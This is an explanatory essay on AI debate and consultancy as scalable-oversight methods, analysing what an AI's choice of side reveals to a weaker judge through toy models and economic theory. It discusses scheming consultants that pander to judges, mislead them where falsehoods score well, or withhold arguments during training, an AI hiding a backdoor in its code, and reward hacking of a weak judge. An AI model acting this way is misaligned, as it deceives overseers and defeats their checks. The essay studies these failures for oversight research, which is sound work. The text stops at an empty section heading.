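# What an AI's choice of side tells the judge in debate and consultancy

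## Debate, consultancy and who picks the side

AI debate and consultancy are procedures for getting trustworthy answers from an AI system that knows more than whoever is checking it. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and a judge, who may question the AI, decides whether to accept that answer. In debate, two AIs argue before the judge, normally for opposite answers. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model. In the simplest case, there are two candidate answers, exactly one is right, and an AI earns a reward when the judge picks the answer it defended.

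Either the experimenter assigns the answer each AI defends, usually at random, or the AI chooses it. When the AI chooses, its choice gives the judge evidence before the first argument, because the AI may well know the correct answer. How much weight the judge should give the choice depends on how the AI came to make it. An AI rewarded for convincing the judge could choose the true answer because true answers are easier to defend, or it could choose whichever answer the judge already favors.

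### Supervision by a weaker judge

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly scored kinds more likely. This works while people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, sorts tasks by whether people can perform them or judge the results. A person can label an image, so a model can learn the task by imitation. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but people know a good one when they see it. On harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to detect, so training on approval rewards answers for looking right. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight.

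The difficulty remains when the judge is an AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. After a while, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. They chose a weaker judge because a developer could easily end up using last year's model to train this year's.

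Debate rests on the hope that a second strong model will find the flaw in the first model's argument and explain it in terms the judge can follow. Irving and colleagues claimed that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could settle whether this holds in a given setting. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh each point as it comes up without having thought of passports beforehand.

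### Consultancy, assigned and open

Consultancy has no opponent, and researchers have mostly used it as a baseline that debate should beat. The standard version comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge was given a question about a short story they had not read, with two possible answers. A consultant who had read the story argued for one answer and could support it with short verified quotations. The judge asked questions and, when ready, stopped and gave a probability for each answer. In this version, called assigned consultancy, the experimenters chose the consultant's answer at random with equal probability.

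Michael and colleagues meant assigned consultancy, which forces the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of RLHF. Nobody proposed it as a way of getting answers. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF may produce a model that merely sounds truthful, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer behaves like such a model.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed training the consultant this way. The consultant picks a side and argues for it, the judge states how likely that side is to be right, and that probability is the consultant's reward. On new questions, the trained consultant picks a side and the user takes it as the final answer, without a judge. Roger argues that wherever the truth is easier to argue for, this training will lead the consultant to argue for it, even if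 the consultant is inclined to deceive.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a version with two differences. First, they used the judge's verdict as the answer, because they wanted to know what training signal a weak judge would supply. Second, they never asked the consultant to choose a side. They took assigned sessions they had already run and selected those in which the assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked the question directly. "Choice" here means the model's own best answer, regardless of what the judge might prefer. The judges could not have known that they were watching an open consultancy, because the sessions were classed as open only afterwards.

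One of the researchers behind the assigned experiments explained the coin flip in a comment under Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own side, a judge who accepts whatever it defends will also be right 90% of the time, without having supervised anything. When a coin flip assigns the side, the judge starts from 50/50, so any accuracy above half must come from the session, which makes two protocols easy to compare. The same commenter agreed that in real debate training the model should choose its own answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out a drawback of the coin flip in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend answers it would never have endorsed, so a win for debate over that baseline means less.

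### Debate, from assigned sides to free ones

In assigned debate, the experimenter also chooses the sides, giving each of the two debaters one of the two answers, so one debater always defends the correct answer. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A debater scored 0 if the judge was certain of its answer, −1 if the judge gave it 50%, and −2 if the judge gave it 25%.

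The game that Irving and colleagues first described had no assigned sides. Both agents see the question and state their answers, which "may be the same". They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Two agents with the same answer can still compete, because the judge would follow an instruction such as to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing", and one of them may support the shared answer better. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", the paper defends this freedom by arguing that if both agents may argue for the truth, the rules reward neither specifically for fooling a human.

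Irving and colleagues wrote that after training, it is enough to stop once the agents have stated their answers, without holding the debate. The user then gets the answer an agent chose, without any arguments for it, so the method's value depends entirely on that choice being a good one.

For their own experiments, though, they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. If an honest agent can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well should become honest on its own. They also assigned sides because two human players left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit. Assigned debate was therefore a test of the game in which agents choose their own sides. Later experiments kept assigning sides until the 2024 work of Kenton and colleagues.

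The effect of free choice is easiest to see in the formal model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019). Two debaters who both know the truth pick their answers simultaneously and then argue. The argument over each pair of answers has a definite value, which is the payoff each debater can expect if both argue as well as possible. Suppose there are two answers, and let v be the value of defending the right one against the wrong one. If the rules treat the debaters alike, two debaters who pick the same answer can each expect 0.

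| | Opponent picks the right answer | Opponent picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick the right answer** | 0 | v |
| **Pick the wrong answer** | −v | 0 |

When v is positive, the right answer gives a debater a higher reward whatever the opponent does, so both debaters pick it. When v is negative, both pick the wrong answer for the same reason. Either way, they choose the same side because that answer wins arguments before this judge.

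Some forms of debate fall between the assigned game and the free one because only one debater chooses its side. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, the protagonist picks the answer it prefers and the antagonist has to argue the opposite. They again inferred the choice from the model's direct answer. They went back through finished debates and labelled as protagonist the debater whose assigned side matched that answer.

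Elasky and colleagues also let the second speaker choose its side. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic declares whether it agrees or disagrees. Neither can switch afterwards, and both can win or both can lose. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate training, one copy of the model likewise writes a solution and another criticises it, and nobody assigns an answer. However, the solver's reward is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. In one version of the instructions, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, which would have meant arguing against its own reward.

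### What a choice of side is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds. Call the answers A and B, and suppose the AI defends A. Then:

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the AI would defend A if A were right, divided by the probability that it would defend A if B were right. When a coin flip decides the side, both probabilities are 0.5 and the ratio is 1, so only the arguments can change the judge's odds.

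When the AI chooses its side, that choice is evidence for the judge. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant's own answer was correct on 84% of the text questions that came without a hidden source article. Suppose a consultant with that accuracy defends its own answer on questions where A and B are right equally often, and is equally good at both. It defends A with probability 0.84 when A is right and 0.16 when B is right, so seeing it defend A should multiply the judge's odds on A by 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. A judge who began at even odds should move to 5.25 to 1, or 84%, before reading any of the argument. A judge who began by giving A a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to about 57%.

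The even balance between A and B matters here because a high rate of correct choices does not guarantee a high ratio. If A is right on 84% of the questions, a consultant that always defends A chooses correctly 84% of the time. But it is just as likely to defend A when B is right, so the ratio is 1 and its choice gives the judge no evidence about which answer is right.

The judge then accounts for the arguments in the same way, multiplying the odds by how much more likely the AI would be to produce these particular arguments for A if A were right than if B were. Below, "side choice" refers only to the first factor, which reflects which answer the AI defends and not how it argues. To estimate that factor, the judge has to know, or guess, how the AI's side was chosen. The factor is 1 if a coin flip assigned the AI to A and 5.25 if the AI chose A as in the example above, even if its opening statement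 is the same in both cases.

### Belief, choice and verdict

The 5.25 figure rests on the assumption that the consultant defends what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs and their choice of side separately. They tested belief behaviourally, by putting moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion to four language models five times each and recording the most frequent response. They discarded every question on which any model changed its stance when the question was reworded. Then they described to each model a judge whose character clashed with its stance, and asked which side it would prefer to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

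An assigned side is even weaker evidence of what a debater believes. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it, and that a debater assigned the false answer may believe it, in which case it can argue as well as its opponent.

The consultant that is right 84% of the time holds a false belief on the other 16% of questions, so even a choice that perfectly reveals its belief will pass those errors on to the judge. If it simply believes A or B, with no degrees of confidence, no way of choosing sides can raise the ratio above 5.25. The ratio will be lower if the consultant sometimes picks a side to suit the judge.

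A judge who reaches the right verdict may have held that opinion from the start, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what each judge thought before showing them any argument. A judge may also defer, accepting an answer because the AI gave it. If the judge always defers, the consultant that picks the right answer 84% of the time has a win rate of 100%, while the judge's accuracy is 84%. If the verdict also determines the reward, that consultant gets full reward even when its answer is wrong.

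To use an AI's choice of side as evidence, a judge has to infer what the AI believes from the side it took, and then infer what is true from what the AI believes. The first inference depends on what the AI stands to gain from each side and on what it expects the judge to accept, and it is harder to check from outside. The second depends on how much the AI knows. The judge therefore needs to know under which incentives and beliefs the answer an AI chooses to defend reveals the answer it thinks is right.

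## When a free choice of side points to the truth

In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that the consultant's reward leads it to choose the answer that is easier to defend, and that this answer is more likely to be true. The argument doesn't require knowing what the consultant believes.

### The convincingness condition

Suppose a question has one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge would give the consultant's best case for the correct answer a score of c_c, and its best case for the incorrect answer a score of c_i. Roger calls these scores the convincingness of the two answers. The consultant's reward is the score of the case it presents, so if it knows both scores, it gets the higher reward by defending the correct answer when c_c is greater than c_i and the incorrect answer when c_c is smaller.

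This condition does not refer to the consultant's motives. Roger had in mind a scheming AI, one that pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. When c_c is greater than c_i, such a consultant gives up reward each time it defends the false answer, so training makes that behaviour rarer. This takes time, and Roger concedes that an AI able to cause a catastrophe in a few actions might do so first. A schemer could also hold back its good arguments throughout training, leaving none to reinforce.

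Suppose the score is the judge's probability that the defended answer is right, with c_c = 0.8 and c_i = 0.6. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts anything above 0.5 accepts whatever the consultant defends and is right half the time. To do better, the judge would need a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.8, and to set it they would have to know how convincing a correct answer usually looks. In open consultancy, the consultant compares 0.8 with 0.6 and defends the correct answer, so the judge can be right without knowing this.

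If the two scores are swapped, open consultancy gives the wrong answer every time, while the lenient judge in assigned consultancy is still right half the time. If the scores are equal, the reward favours neither answer, and a scheming consultant can pick the wrong one without losing any reward. Roger's response is that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin without consulting the AI.

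### A noisy judge

Real judges are erratic, and Roger's first toy model shows how this affects each protocol. Scores can now be positive or negative, with 0 as the neutral value. The scores c_c and c_i are independent and normally distributed with means ε and −ε and the same standard deviation σ. With ε = 0.1σ, correct answers are more convincing on average, but the noise is much larger than the difference.

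In assigned consultancy, suppose the judge accepts the defended answer if its score is above 0. The judge then accepts a correct answer, or rejects an incorrect one, with probability Φ(ε/σ) = Φ(0.1), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Accuracy is therefore about 54%.

Now suppose the judge sees both cases side by side and picks the one with the higher score. The difference c_c − c_i has mean 2ε and standard deviation √2σ, so the judge is right with probability Φ(2ε/√2σ) = Φ(0.141), about 56%. Roger uses this as his model of debate, in which neither debater answers the other. The model assumes that seeing the cases together doesn't change how convincing either one is, which he admits is somewhat unrealistic.

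Suppose the consultant in open consultancy knows the averages but can't predict the noise. It expects a score of 0.1σ for the correct answer and −0.1σ for the incorrect one, so it always defends the correct answer. A user who takes the chosen side as the answer is right 100% of the time. The judge's verdict on the same session would be right only 54% of the time, so the improvement comes from using the choice and ignoring the verdict.

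The consultant still learns from the judge because training pools many verdicts. After 200 verdicts on each kind of answer, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/200) = 0.1σ, half the size of the real difference. A few hundred poor verdicts are thus enough for the consultant to learn that correct answers score higher, provided it can tell which answers are correct. Debate can pool verdicts too, if a debater's wins and losses also train its choice of answer. Roger accepted this point when another researcher raised it. The gap between 56% and 100% therefore comes mostly from comparing a single verdict with a policy trained on many.

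The result also depends on how much the consultant knows about the judge. If it can foresee all the noise, it will defend whichever answer will score higher on that question, which is the correct one only 56% of the time. If it can foresee only a share s of the noise variance, the predictable part of c_c − c_i has mean 2ε and standard deviation σ√(2s), so the consultant picks the correct answer with probability Φ(0.141/√s). The last column below gives the likelihood ratio of the side choice, assuming the consultant is equally reliable whichever answer is right.

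| Share of noise the consultant foresees | Chance that it defends the correct answer | Likelihood ratio of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | unlimited |
| 1% | 92% | 11.7 |
| 10% | 67% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 56% | 1.25 |

The consultant's choice of side reveals less about the right answer as the consultant gets better at predicting the judge, and most of this loss comes with the first small improvements in prediction. A consultant that can foresee a tenth of the judge's noise defends the wrong answer on a third of questions. Its average reward rises throughout, so the loss can't be detected from the reward.

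Roger expected that 2024 models, without special training, would be poor at predicting when the wrong answer would be easier to argue, so he thought honesty would be their best strategy on most questions. He gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. A more capable consultant, or one trained for longer against the same judge, should be better at predicting when the wrong answer is easier to argue.

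### A judge who understands little, and a consultant that works first

In Roger's second toy model, the consultant supports its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, and the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation in favour of the correct answer makes the judge certain of it. A quotation in any other language leaves the judge at 50%. The consultant doesn't know which language the judge reads, so it can't predict which quotations the judge will understand.

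Suppose 2% of the texts are in Spanish. In debate, the judge then gets those questions right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 51%. In open consultancy, the consultant's expected reward is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 for defending the correct answer and at most 0.50 for defending the incorrect one, which no quotation can prove. This difference of 0.01 is enough to make the consultant defend the correct answer on every question, including the 98% where the judge can't understand the text.

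Here, too, the choice points to the truth only if the consultant doesn't know which languages the judge reads. If it learns that the judge reads only Spanish, both answers earn it 0.5 on texts in other languages, so it can mislead the judge on those texts without losing any reward.

The third model depends on the consultant not knowing the answer at the start. For example, a complex mathematical claim might be settled only by a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A consultant with an assigned side should avoid doing the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will contradict the answer it has to defend. If it can reason aloud before choosing a side, its best strategy is to do the calculation and defend the result. The judge can encourage this by treating a calculation that doesn't obviously favor one side as a sign of good faith.

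Debaters could also reason before settling on an answer. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to make the case for the correct answer, but thought it might be a terrible way to make the case for the incorrect one. Someone who must defend a false claim can't keep calculating until it comes out true. The third model still works only if c_c is greater than c_i, because a consultant that could fake an equally convincing calculation for the other result would have no reason to do the real one.

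### Why equal stakes make a choice credible

Apart from the arguments that follow it, the announcement "I will defend A" takes no effort to make, and the judge can't check whether it is sincere. Economists call such a message cheap talk and study when it can carry information in equilibrium, where neither the sender nor the receiver could gain by changing strategy alone.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, showed that an adviser whose praise isn't believable may still be believed about which of two things is better. In one of their examples, a professor recommends two students to an employer, who will hire anyone with an expected quality above 3/5. Each student's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the professor knows it. Without advice, the employer expects 1/2 from each student and hires neither. The employer would disregard the professor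 if she called both excellent, because she wants both to be hired whatever their quality. But if she ranks them, the employer expects 2/3 from the better student and 1/3 from the other, and hires the better one. The ranking is believable because praising one student means criticizing the other, so the professor can't exaggerate the quality of both. She also has a reason to rank them correctly, since she gains more from placing a good student than a weak one.

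In a later model, the adviser doesn't care about quality at all. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) describes a seller with two products who wants to sell either one. The customer may also walk away, and the value of doing so is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller gives no advice, each product has an expected value of 1/2, and the chance of a sale is 1/2. If the seller truthfully names the better product, its expected value and the chance of a sale are both 2/3. Naming the worse one would also give a 2/3 chance, so the seller has nothing to gain by lying.

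A consultant that gets the same reward for winning with either answer is in a similar position, with the judge's rejection in place of the customer walking away. If the judge starts at even odds and trusts the consultant's choice, the earlier consultant that is right 84% of the time gets a reward of 0.84 whichever answer it defends, so it loses nothing by choosing honestly. If the judge leaned towards A beforehand, defending A would bring a higher reward, and the consultant would have a reason to pander.

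Equal stakes remove the reason to lie but don't give the adviser a reason to tell the truth. The seller would do just as well naming a product at random, as long as the customer kept believing the advice. There is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. The professor has a reason to be honest because she prefers to place the better student. In consultancy, a higher score for the correct answer gives the consultant a similar preference. Roger's condition is therefore consistent with the theory of cheap talk. Equal rewards for the two sides make an honest choice possible, and the difference between c_c and c_i gives the consultant a reason to make it.

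### An adviser who cares which answer wins

Now suppose the adviser wants the judge to pick A whether or not A is right. The adviser would always send whichever message made the judge most likely to pick A. The judge would then hear the same message whether A or B was right, and would learn nothing from it. The lecture slides on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare give this as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative.

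An AI could be in this position if it were asked whether code it had written contained a backdoor. The reward for winning is the same for "yes" and "no", but the AI may have its own stake in "no". If "no" is false and the stake is worth k in units of reward, the AI will defend "no" whenever c_i + k is greater than c_c. Training on the reward should reduce k, except in the cases Roger lists.

The adviser's choice can still carry some information if the judge can decline both options. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) describe a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1, and 0 if nothing passes. The lawmaker prefers to pass a reform only if its chance of being the good one is above 3/4, and is indifferent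 at exactly 3/4. If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

In the equilibrium Lipnowski and Ravid describe, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. After hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker gives it a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 of being good and passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 is therefore worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes. A recommendation of reform 2 has a likelihood ratio of 3, while a recommendation of reform 1 is conclusive, because the think tank makes it only when reform 1 is good. Lipnowski and Ravid describe the think tank as gaining credibility by degrading the information that serves its own interest.

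Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (2019), calculated how quickly advice becomes less reliable as the adviser's stake in one option grows. Their client chooses between A, B and an outside option. One of A and B is worth 1 to the client and the other nothing, and the outside option is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1. The adviser earns r times as much if the client takes A as if the client takes B. Let λ be the share of the cases where B is better in which the adviser recommends A. The client then accepts a recommendation of A with probability 1/(1 + λ) and always accepts a recommendation of B. The adviser is willing to make either recommendation only if r/(1 + λ) = 1, so λ = r − 1.

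If A pays 20% more than B, the adviser falsely recommends A in 20% of the cases where B is better, and the likelihood ratio of a recommendation for A is 1/0.2 = 5. If A pays 50% more, the ratio is 2. If A pays double, the adviser always recommends it, and the ratio is 1.

They also tested the game on 80 students in four sessions. When advisers earned $8 for either option, they made false recommendations about 10% of the time, and clients followed 79% of the recommendations. When A paid $10 and B paid $5, advisers falsely recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and B in 13% of the cases where A was better. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation for A fell from about 8 to about 2. It stayed above 1 because many students were reluctant to lie, and we can't count on that reluctance in a model trained to win.

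In another round, clients couldn't see whether their adviser had equal or unequal stakes. Advisers with equal stakes recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, apparently because recommending A looked suspicious. A judge who suspects that the consultant wants a particular answer to win could likewise push a neutral consultant towards the other answer.

### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, who had led a 2024 study of debate between persuasive language models and had commented on a draft of Roger's post, rejected its starting point. He replied that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. The same argument for the correct answer might score c_c when a lone consultant makes it and a different value, d_c, when a debater does. In a debate, the judge has to divide belief between the two answers, so d_c and the incorrect answer's score, d_i, add up to 1. In consultancy,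 the judge sees only one case at a time, so both answers can score highly.

Khan gives the example of whether √3 is rational, meaning it can be written as a fraction of whole numbers. It isn't, but he could write a plausible argument either way, and a judge who isn't an expert might accept whichever one a consultant presented, so both might score 0.8. In a debate, the judge would have to choose between the arguments, and an opponent could point out the faulty step. Khan therefore said he had "no reason to believe" that c_c is greater than c_i in consultancy. Training may push a schemer towards the truth in debate because truth is easier to argue for, he wrote, but this idea "has no grounding in consultancy".

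Khan objected to the noisy model for the same reason. By assuming that two cases presented side by side don't affect each other, Roger had removed the exchange between experts that debate is meant to provide. Khan also thought Roger had concentrated on the easy questions, where the truth is more convincing and both forms of consultancy work well enough. When the falsehood is more convincing, assigned consultancy is better, because in open consultancy the schemer will take every chance to mislead the judge.

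Khan considered open consultancy the better baseline for AI control, the field that studies how to use AIs safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In that setting, the judge may be limited mainly by the resources available for checking. In scalable oversight, the judge lacks the expertise to check the argument at all, and Khan expected convincing falsehoods to be a larger problem.

Roger replied that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, in large part because the interaction between arguments often matters. He said that when it starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. He conceded that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy, and he changed "always" to "usually" in the post. But he still thought that people should be able to identify questions on which the judge has no useful signal,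 and that a coin toss would be enough for those questions.

Khan is right that convincingness depends on the protocol, so Roger's comparison with debate fails. The condition itself is unaffected, because it needs only the values of c_c and c_i in consultancy. The √3 example doesn't settle the matter either, because a consultant that knows only the average scores will still defend the true proof if it averages 0.80 and the false one 0.78. Roger's fallback is weaker, because both arguments about √3 would look good to someone who can't follow them, and that person may not realise that the judge has no signal.

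### How well lone persuaders defend falsehoods

Results from assigned consultancy give an estimate of the difference between c_c and c_i. If a coin toss assigns the side, then:

judge accuracy = ½ + ½ × (acceptance rate for correct answers − acceptance rate for incorrect answers)

At 50% accuracy, the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half the judges began with a correct general belief and half with an erroneous one, so their starting opinions roughly cancelled out. Accuracy went from 51.25% before consultancy to 48.75% after. By the formula, judges then accepted incorrect answers 2.5 percentage points more often than correct ones, which is no real difference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged factual claims about COVID-19, consultancy lowered accuracy by 1.3%, while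 debate raised it by 6.9%.

These results favour Khan, though they don't rule out a small advantage for the truth. Roger's noisy model predicts only 54% accuracy in assigned consultancy, which would be hard to distinguish from 50% in a small experiment.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They had a language model argue for assigned answers to questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, in conversations of up to five minutes. Across four experiments, they found little sign that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. True answers had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right in four earlier conversations moved people's confidence towards its position by an estimated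 45 points on average, and by 46 points when that position was false. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong throughout persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right.

Jones and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong. In an earlier check, 90 students averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing. Many of the false answers must have seemed natural, which made them easier to defend than most falsehoods, but judges also need the most help on questions like these.

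*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that models can argue well for falsehoods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards incorrect answers, but only Claude was significantly better at steering them towards correct ones.

Roger's evidence came from Khan's 2024 experiments. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that couldn't see the source text accepted one-sided arguments for the correct answer much more often than arguments for the incorrect one. This was still true when the consultant wrote several arguments and kept the most persuasive, although the difference in acceptance rates shrank as the number of arguments grew. Roger expected the difference in log odds to keep growing. If acceptance rose from 60% to 90% for incorrect answers and from 90% to 99% for correct ones, the gap would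 shrink from 30 points to 9, but the odds ratio would rise from 6 to 11. Khan's consultants could quote from the text they were arguing about, whereas the assistants of Jones and colleagues could offer only their reasoning.

The result can even depend on how persuasion is measured. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the study of models' beliefs on contested questions, found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they believed. But in pairwise comparisons of quality, the arguments that went against the models' beliefs were rated higher. This fits Khan's view that an argument has no single degree of convincingness.

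One way to account for his point is to measure the difference separately for each protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes such a measure, the agent score difference, which is the reward an AI gets for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one. In consultancy, this is c_c − c_i. Unlike judge accuracy, it can be measured without assumptions about whether or how the consultant chooses its side.

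The consultant's choice can be unreliable even when the correct answer scores higher on average. In Roger's noisy model, the average difference in score is 0.2σ however much the consultant knows about the judge, but the chance that the consultant defends the correct answer ranges from 56% to 100%. The judge would also need to know how well the consultant can identify the questions on which the wrong answer will score higher.

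## Unraveling: what withheld evidence and an undefended side reveal

An AI's announcement that it will defend A is cheap talk, but its arguments for A may include what economists call verifiable evidence, such as a quotation from a text. The judge can check this evidence, and the AI can withhold it but can't invent it. Under certain conditions, a sender who is free to stay silent will still reveal all of its evidence, because the judge takes silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavorable. Similar reasoning lets the judge learn something about the answer an AI chose not to defend.

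### How silence comes to mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can't lie about it, but may say as little as they like. In his example, a box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer assumes the worst that the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

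Suppose, for example, that a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that the buyer pays whatever quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 5 can get 5 by disclosing it, so they do. The buyer now expects a silent seller's quality to be between 1 and 4, and pays 2.5. Sellers with quality 4 then disclose, and the buyer pays silent sellers only 2. Once sellers with quality 3 disclose, that falls to 1.5. Sellers with quality 2 now also do better by disclosing, although they would have lost money by disclosing at the start. Only sellers with quality 1 stay silent, and the buyer pays them 1.

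This process is called unraveling. A buyer can work out its end point at once, so it doesn't have to happen over time. In any group of silent sellers whose qualities differ, the best seller is worth more than the group's average and would gain by disclosing, so no such group can last.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product. The salesman may report or conceal each fact but can't misreport it, and his commission rises with the amount the buyer orders. In equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom set aside equilibria in which the buyer ignores every report, as can happen in cheap talk, because it would be strange for a buyer to ignore a precise fact they know to be true.

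For an AI that holds evidence for the answer it defends, full disclosure depends on these conditions:

- The AI can't fake evidence.
- Showing evidence costs it nothing.
- The judge knows that the AI has evidence.
- The judge knows which verdict the AI wants.
- The judge is sceptical enough to assume the worst about anything missing.
- The AI gains from every improvement in the judge's opinion of its case.

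The last condition is easy to overlook. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) studied cases where the sender has nothing to gain from full disclosure. For example, if a buyer proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product, the monopolist will charge her that full amount. They found that such games have many equilibria, including some in which the sender reveals little or nothing.

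A judge who gives only a win or a loss can create the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts the AI's answer whenever the expected quality of its evidence is at least 3 on the 1-to-5 scale. If the AI stays silent at every level of quality, the judge expects 3 and accepts. The AI has no reason to show evidence of quality 5, because it already wins without it. If its reward is instead the probability the judge assigns to its answer, showing stronger evidence raises its reward, and unraveling can begin.

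### The side that nobody defends

When an experimenter assigns a consultant to argue for A, the judge can use unraveling to learn only about the evidence for A. If the consultant shows only a weak quotation, a judge who trusts that the conditions above hold can infer that no stronger evidence for A exists. The consultant would withhold evidence for B however strong it was, so the judge learns nothing from its absence.

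A judge learns something about B when the consultant chooses its side. Let a and b be the strengths of the strongest checkable cases for A and B. Suppose each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. The consultant knows both and defends the answer with the stronger case. The judge sees a case for A of strength 0.6.

If a coin toss had assigned the consultant to A, b could be anything from 0 to 1, and the judge would expect it to be 0.5. But the consultant chose A, so b must be below 0.6. Every value from 0 to 0.6 is equally likely, so the judge should expect 0.3. The judge reads the same case for A either way, but should expect it to lead the case for B by 0.1 if the side was assigned and by 0.3 if the consultant chose it.

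With a weaker case, the difference can reverse the verdict. Suppose the judge wants to pick the answer with the stronger case and sees a case for A worth 0.4. If the consultant was assigned A, the judge expects the case for B to be worth 0.5 and picks B, but if the consultant chose A, the judge expects only 0.2 for B and picks A. The judge finds the stronger case 75% of the time with an assigned consultant and always with one that chooses. The stronger case may still belong to the wrong answer, so what the choice reveals about the truth depends on how often the right answer is easier to defend.

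Milgrom proved a similar result for a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer infers that each unreported fact is no better than the weakest one reported. A consultant that has two cases but can present only one is in much the same position, except that the case it leaves out supports the rival answer.

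The inference about B fails if the consultant doesn't care which case it shows. If the judge reasons as above, they will accept whatever the consultant defends, since a is always greater than a/2. The consultant then wins with either answer and, like Chakraborty and Harbaugh's seller with two products, might as well choose at random. If it does, the judge should go back to expecting 0.5 for B.

The choice is reliable evidence only if the consultant's chance of winning rises with the strength of the case it shows. A reward equal to the judge's probability, as in open consultancy, has the same effect. The judge can take the choice into account without removing the consultant's incentive to show the stronger case. If the case shown has strength a, the judge expects the other side's case to have strength a/2, and the chance of acceptance depends on the gap between them, that gap is a − a/2 =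 a/2, which still grows with a. The chance of winning also has to rise in the same way for both answers, or the consultant may pander.

### Evidence the consultant may not have

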